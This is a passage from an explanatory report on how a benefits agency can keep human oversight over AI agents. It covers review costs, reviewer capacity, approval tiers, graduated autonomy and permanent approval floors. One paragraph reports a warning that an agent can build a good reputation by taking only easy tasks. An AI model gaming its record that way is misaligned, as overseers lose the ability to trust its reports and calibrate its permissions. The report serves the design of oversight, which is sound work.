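The formula uses the same loss for both kinds of mistake. But a family wrongly refused may lose its home, while wrongly overturning a correct refusal means paying someone who isn't entitled. If the second mistake costs only £3,000, review is worth about £101 per case even when reviewers catch 40% of errors. The agency could change the sign of the result by changing this one assumption, so it should publish the figure it uses and explain it.

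The formula also treats each case separately. An official who sees the agent misread the same kind of payslip three times may spare hundreds of families the same error later, but the calculation for those three cases doesn't include that benefit.

The formula's largest omission is the value of having someone who can answer for the decision. If the agency reserved the 400 grave cases for that reason, a person still decides them, even at a net value of −£66 each. The total loss of £26,400 a month, partly in staff time but mostly in extra harm to families and public funds, is a reason to improve the review rather than abandon it. For example, officials could spend an hour on each case instead of half an hour and phone the family. This would double the cost to £60 per case, but if they then caught 70% of errors and wrongly overturned only 0.5% of correct decisions, the net value would rise to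 +£122 per case.

If review could not be improved, keeping officials for the sake of accountability would mean that about nine in 400 cases had errors instead of eight, a much smaller harm than in the sentencing example.

### Whether there are enough people

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states that the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' available time. At six minutes each, 10,000 cases need 1,000 hours, nearly four times what the two officials have. If the officials instead spend 30 minutes on each of the 400 grave cases, they use 200 hours and have 60 left for appeals and spot checks.

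Six minutes is realistic for a quick check of the figures. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes a US state that reviews food-assistance cases before it pays them. Experienced caseworkers took under five minutes to check only a household's income, and timing exercises suggested that a broader check would take about seven and a half. Neither check leaves time to phone a family and ask why a document is missing.

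Reviewers with too many cases may become lenient without intending to. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, whose promotions reduce the time they get for each application. After a promotion, examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

An agency can make better use of its reviewers' hours by choosing which cases to check. In simulations based on public data, Chohlas-Wood compared two ways of doing this. One used a statistical model to rank cases by their risk of error. The other added AI flags that pointed reviewers to specific discrepancies, such as wages that didn't match a payslip. Using the risk model alone cost about seven times as much as combining it with the flags. The result assumes, among other things, that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect and that reviewers would correct 80% of the real errors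 they were shown. The flags can't reveal income that a household never mentioned.

In these simulations, the targeted review is a second look at a case a caseworker has already decided, whereas in the invented agency nobody has decided the case before the review. Targeting therefore suits the 9,600 cases that the agency has good reason to delegate, but not the 400 it has reserved. The data also cover only households that receive food assistance, so they can't show how often a state wrongly refuses a family.

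Demand can also outgrow the staff. If a recession doubled the grave cases to 800, reviewing them would take 400 hours, but the officials would still have only 260. The agency would do better to delay proposed refusals until it can hire or transfer more people, and to keep paying existing claimants in the meantime. Cutting each review to 15 minutes would fit the work into the available hours, but it would hide the shortage that a queue makes visible.

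### Whether to use the machine at all

If reviewers can't judge the cases well, or there are too few reviewers, what the agency should do depends on why it wanted human review. If the only reason was to catch errors, and the agent makes fewer errors than officials do, the agency can let the agent decide. If the reason was accountability, officials should decide without the agent until people can review its decisions properly.

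Some decisions must be made faster than a person can judge them, however many staff are available. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. When the decision can't wait that long, a person can't approve each action, and the organisation has to choose between supervised automation and no automation. Benefit decisions can nearly always wait, so an agency can rarely use lack of time to justify leaving people out.

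Other uses are wrong even when a capable person oversees them. Green thinks governments should first set "red lines" around uses that violate basic rights, and gives police facial recognition and predictive policing as examples. He thinks neither better accuracy nor better oversight would fix these uses, and good oversight could even make them harder to oppose.

Green describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition error. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation. The chief himself said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put such a system into use.

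For uses that cross no red line, Green asks how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can make most or all of the decisions that need little discretion, and too much human involvement may make those decisions worse. An untrustworthy one should have no part in decisions that need a lot of discretion. In the remaining cases, people should decide by default, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

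A benefits agency might want software that analyzes phone calls to estimate whether claimants are lying. Requiring an official to confirm each estimate wouldn't make the software acceptable. The official can't check the software's analysis of someone's voice, and may suspect an honest claimant just because a warning appeared.

### How published schemes draw the line

In May 2026, an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore produced a scheme for managing agents that combined practices from developers, researchers and governments. Under the scheme, an organisation chooses the points at which a person must decide, based on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The organisation can relax its approval requirements as agents prove reliable, an approach called graduated autonomy.

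Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, first ask whether a task needs an agent at all. Before building one, a team has to explain why something simpler won't do and state how much better the agent must be. In their example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges has to cut delays by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. They reject an agent if a fixed workflow already performs adequately. By that test, the invented agency shouldn't use an agent for its 8,200 awards, because a checklist program like Scotland's could handle them.

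When a task justifies using an agent, Arora and colleagues sort the agent's actions into three tiers. The agent can take some actions on its own, must propose others for a person to approve, and must never take the rest, whatever its instructions. The hospital agent may read charts on its own and draft discharge instructions for a clinician to approve, but it must never sign a discharge order.

The choice between the second and third tiers affects how easily an official can rubber-stamp a decision. If a refusal is in the second tier, the agent writes the letter and sends it when an official clicks "approve". In the third tier, the agent can prepare the file, but the official has to issue the refusal. An official can still do that carelessly, but it takes more than a click. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and haven't yet tested the scheme on real systems.

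*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how much of their everyday tasks people want AI to do. The 289 respondents were American adults who had used AI before, and each saw nine tasks from a set of 45. They wanted an AI system to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. They wanted full automation most often for communication (25.3%) and least often for mental health and emotional support (10.0%).

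People wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more or had already used it for the same task, and less if they worried that automation would make life less fulfilling. Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a person keeps the final say on important points. Many respondents asked for a mixture of help and independent action, but only 8.8% of the classifiable written answers included an explicit request to keep review, approval or final control. People who wanted no automation weren't asked the question that prompted these answers.

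These preferences are a reasonable guide for designing a personal assistant. They are less useful to a benefits agency, because the respondents were choosing what to hand over in their own lives, in hypothetical scenarios, whereas a claimant doesn't choose the agency's software. Someone might gladly let an agent answer their email but still object to one stopping their payments.

### Whether a good record can release a decision

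The schemes disagree most about whether an agent can, by proving reliable, gain the authority to make a decision that people now make. Graduated autonomy allows this. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs that follows a similar rule. Its agents need approval for riskier changes and for every job they submit, and its designers would drop that requirement for a type of action only after evidence that the agent can do it reliably without human correction.

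In *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, Taneja and Weber (2026), who work for a company called Pheo that makes software to control what agents do, set out how much evidence an agent needs before it can act without approval. A common rule lets an agent act alone after ten clean approvals, but ten successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 25.9%, at 95% confidence. They propose basing the required number on how much risk the organisation will accept. Even so, 13 of the 33 types of action in their system never become automatic, because they are too severe. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly sets a "permanent approval floor", under which a human must always approve irreversible and far-reaching actions when a mistake could do more harm than the agent's record can justify risking.

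| Scheme | What keeps a decision with people | Can a good record release it? |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated autonomy | Risk, reversibility and sensitivity | Yes |
| *PegasusAI Studio* | A riskier type of action | Yes, one type at a time |
| Taneja and Weber | Severity of the action | Yes for 20 types of action, never for 13 |
| *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* | Irreversible, far-reaching effects | Not above the permanent floor |
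| Arora and colleagues | The tier a team assigns | Not for prohibited actions |
| Green | Need for discretion, and red lines | Not by itself |
| Wheeler and colleagues | What users want to keep | Not tested, but trust and experience go with more delegation |

Much of this disagreement comes from treating all reserved decisions alike. If an agency keeps a decision only because the agent might be wrong, a long enough record of correct decisions on the same kind of case removes the reason. That record doesn't matter when the agency keeps the decision so that a person can answer for it. Decisions that nobody can test, such as releasing the engineered mosquito, may also have to stay with people.

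Some of these schemes also allow their "never" rules to be changed. Arora and colleagues' third tier binds the agent "regardless of instructions", but the team that wrote the policy can rewrite it. Pistillo and colleagues ask AI companies for a stronger limit, a list of decisions that stay with people regardless of how capable agents become.

When an agent's track record can count toward the decision to delegate, the agency has to read it carefully. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can build a good reputation by taking only easy tasks. Even a good overall reputation may not be enough to trust an agent with a high-stakes task. A system with a low average error rate can also have a much higher error rate in a small group of cases, as with the sentencing machine.

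An agent's record under human review may also reflect the reviewers' work. If officials correct the agent's mistakes before any letters go out, the results will look accurate even when its proposals weren't. Even a hundred approvals don't show that the proposals were sound if officials approved them unread. The agency should keep the agent's original proposals and compare them with decisions officials made without seeing those proposals.

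A new version of the agent needs fresh evidence. Arora and colleagues would have teams re-test both the agent's accuracy and the boundaries between tiers after every model upgrade. Tomašev and colleagues would automatically withdraw an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly dropped. An agency that relaxes a rule after good results should restore it just as quickly after bad ones.

### Sorting the agency's decisions

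With these answers, the agency can put its decisions into four groups.

| Group | Decisions | Cases a month | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated | Awards and renewals under fixed criteria | 8,200 | Check a sample |
| Delegated with appeal | Small refusals under fixed rules, such as the £40 grant | 1,400 | Reconsider any case on request |
| Reserved | Refusing, cutting or ending a benefit that a family lives on, including by closing a claim as incomplete | 400 | Judge every case before it takes effect |
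| Not to be automated | Judging honesty from a claimant's voice; choosing whom to investigate by nationality | None | Refuse to use the software |

If 5% of the families with minor refusals appeal and each appeal takes half an hour, the officials spend 35 hours a month on appeals. The reserved cases take another 200 hours, which leaves 25 hours, enough to check 250 of the awards at six minutes each. In the EU, the agency would probably also need a law allowing it to refuse even a £40 statutory grant by machine.

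The agent can help choose whom to investigate by comparing declared incomes with tax records and flagging mismatches for an official, provided that payments continue while the official looks into them. If a flag alone stopped a payment, flagging would be a reserved decision. Officials should also examine some cases chosen at random to find out whether the flags single out some families unfairly.

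A case can also turn out to be more serious than others in its group. If a parent has no money left that week, refusing a £40 grant may mean that their child misses school. The agent should pass the case to an official as soon as the parent explains this, without waiting for a formal appeal.
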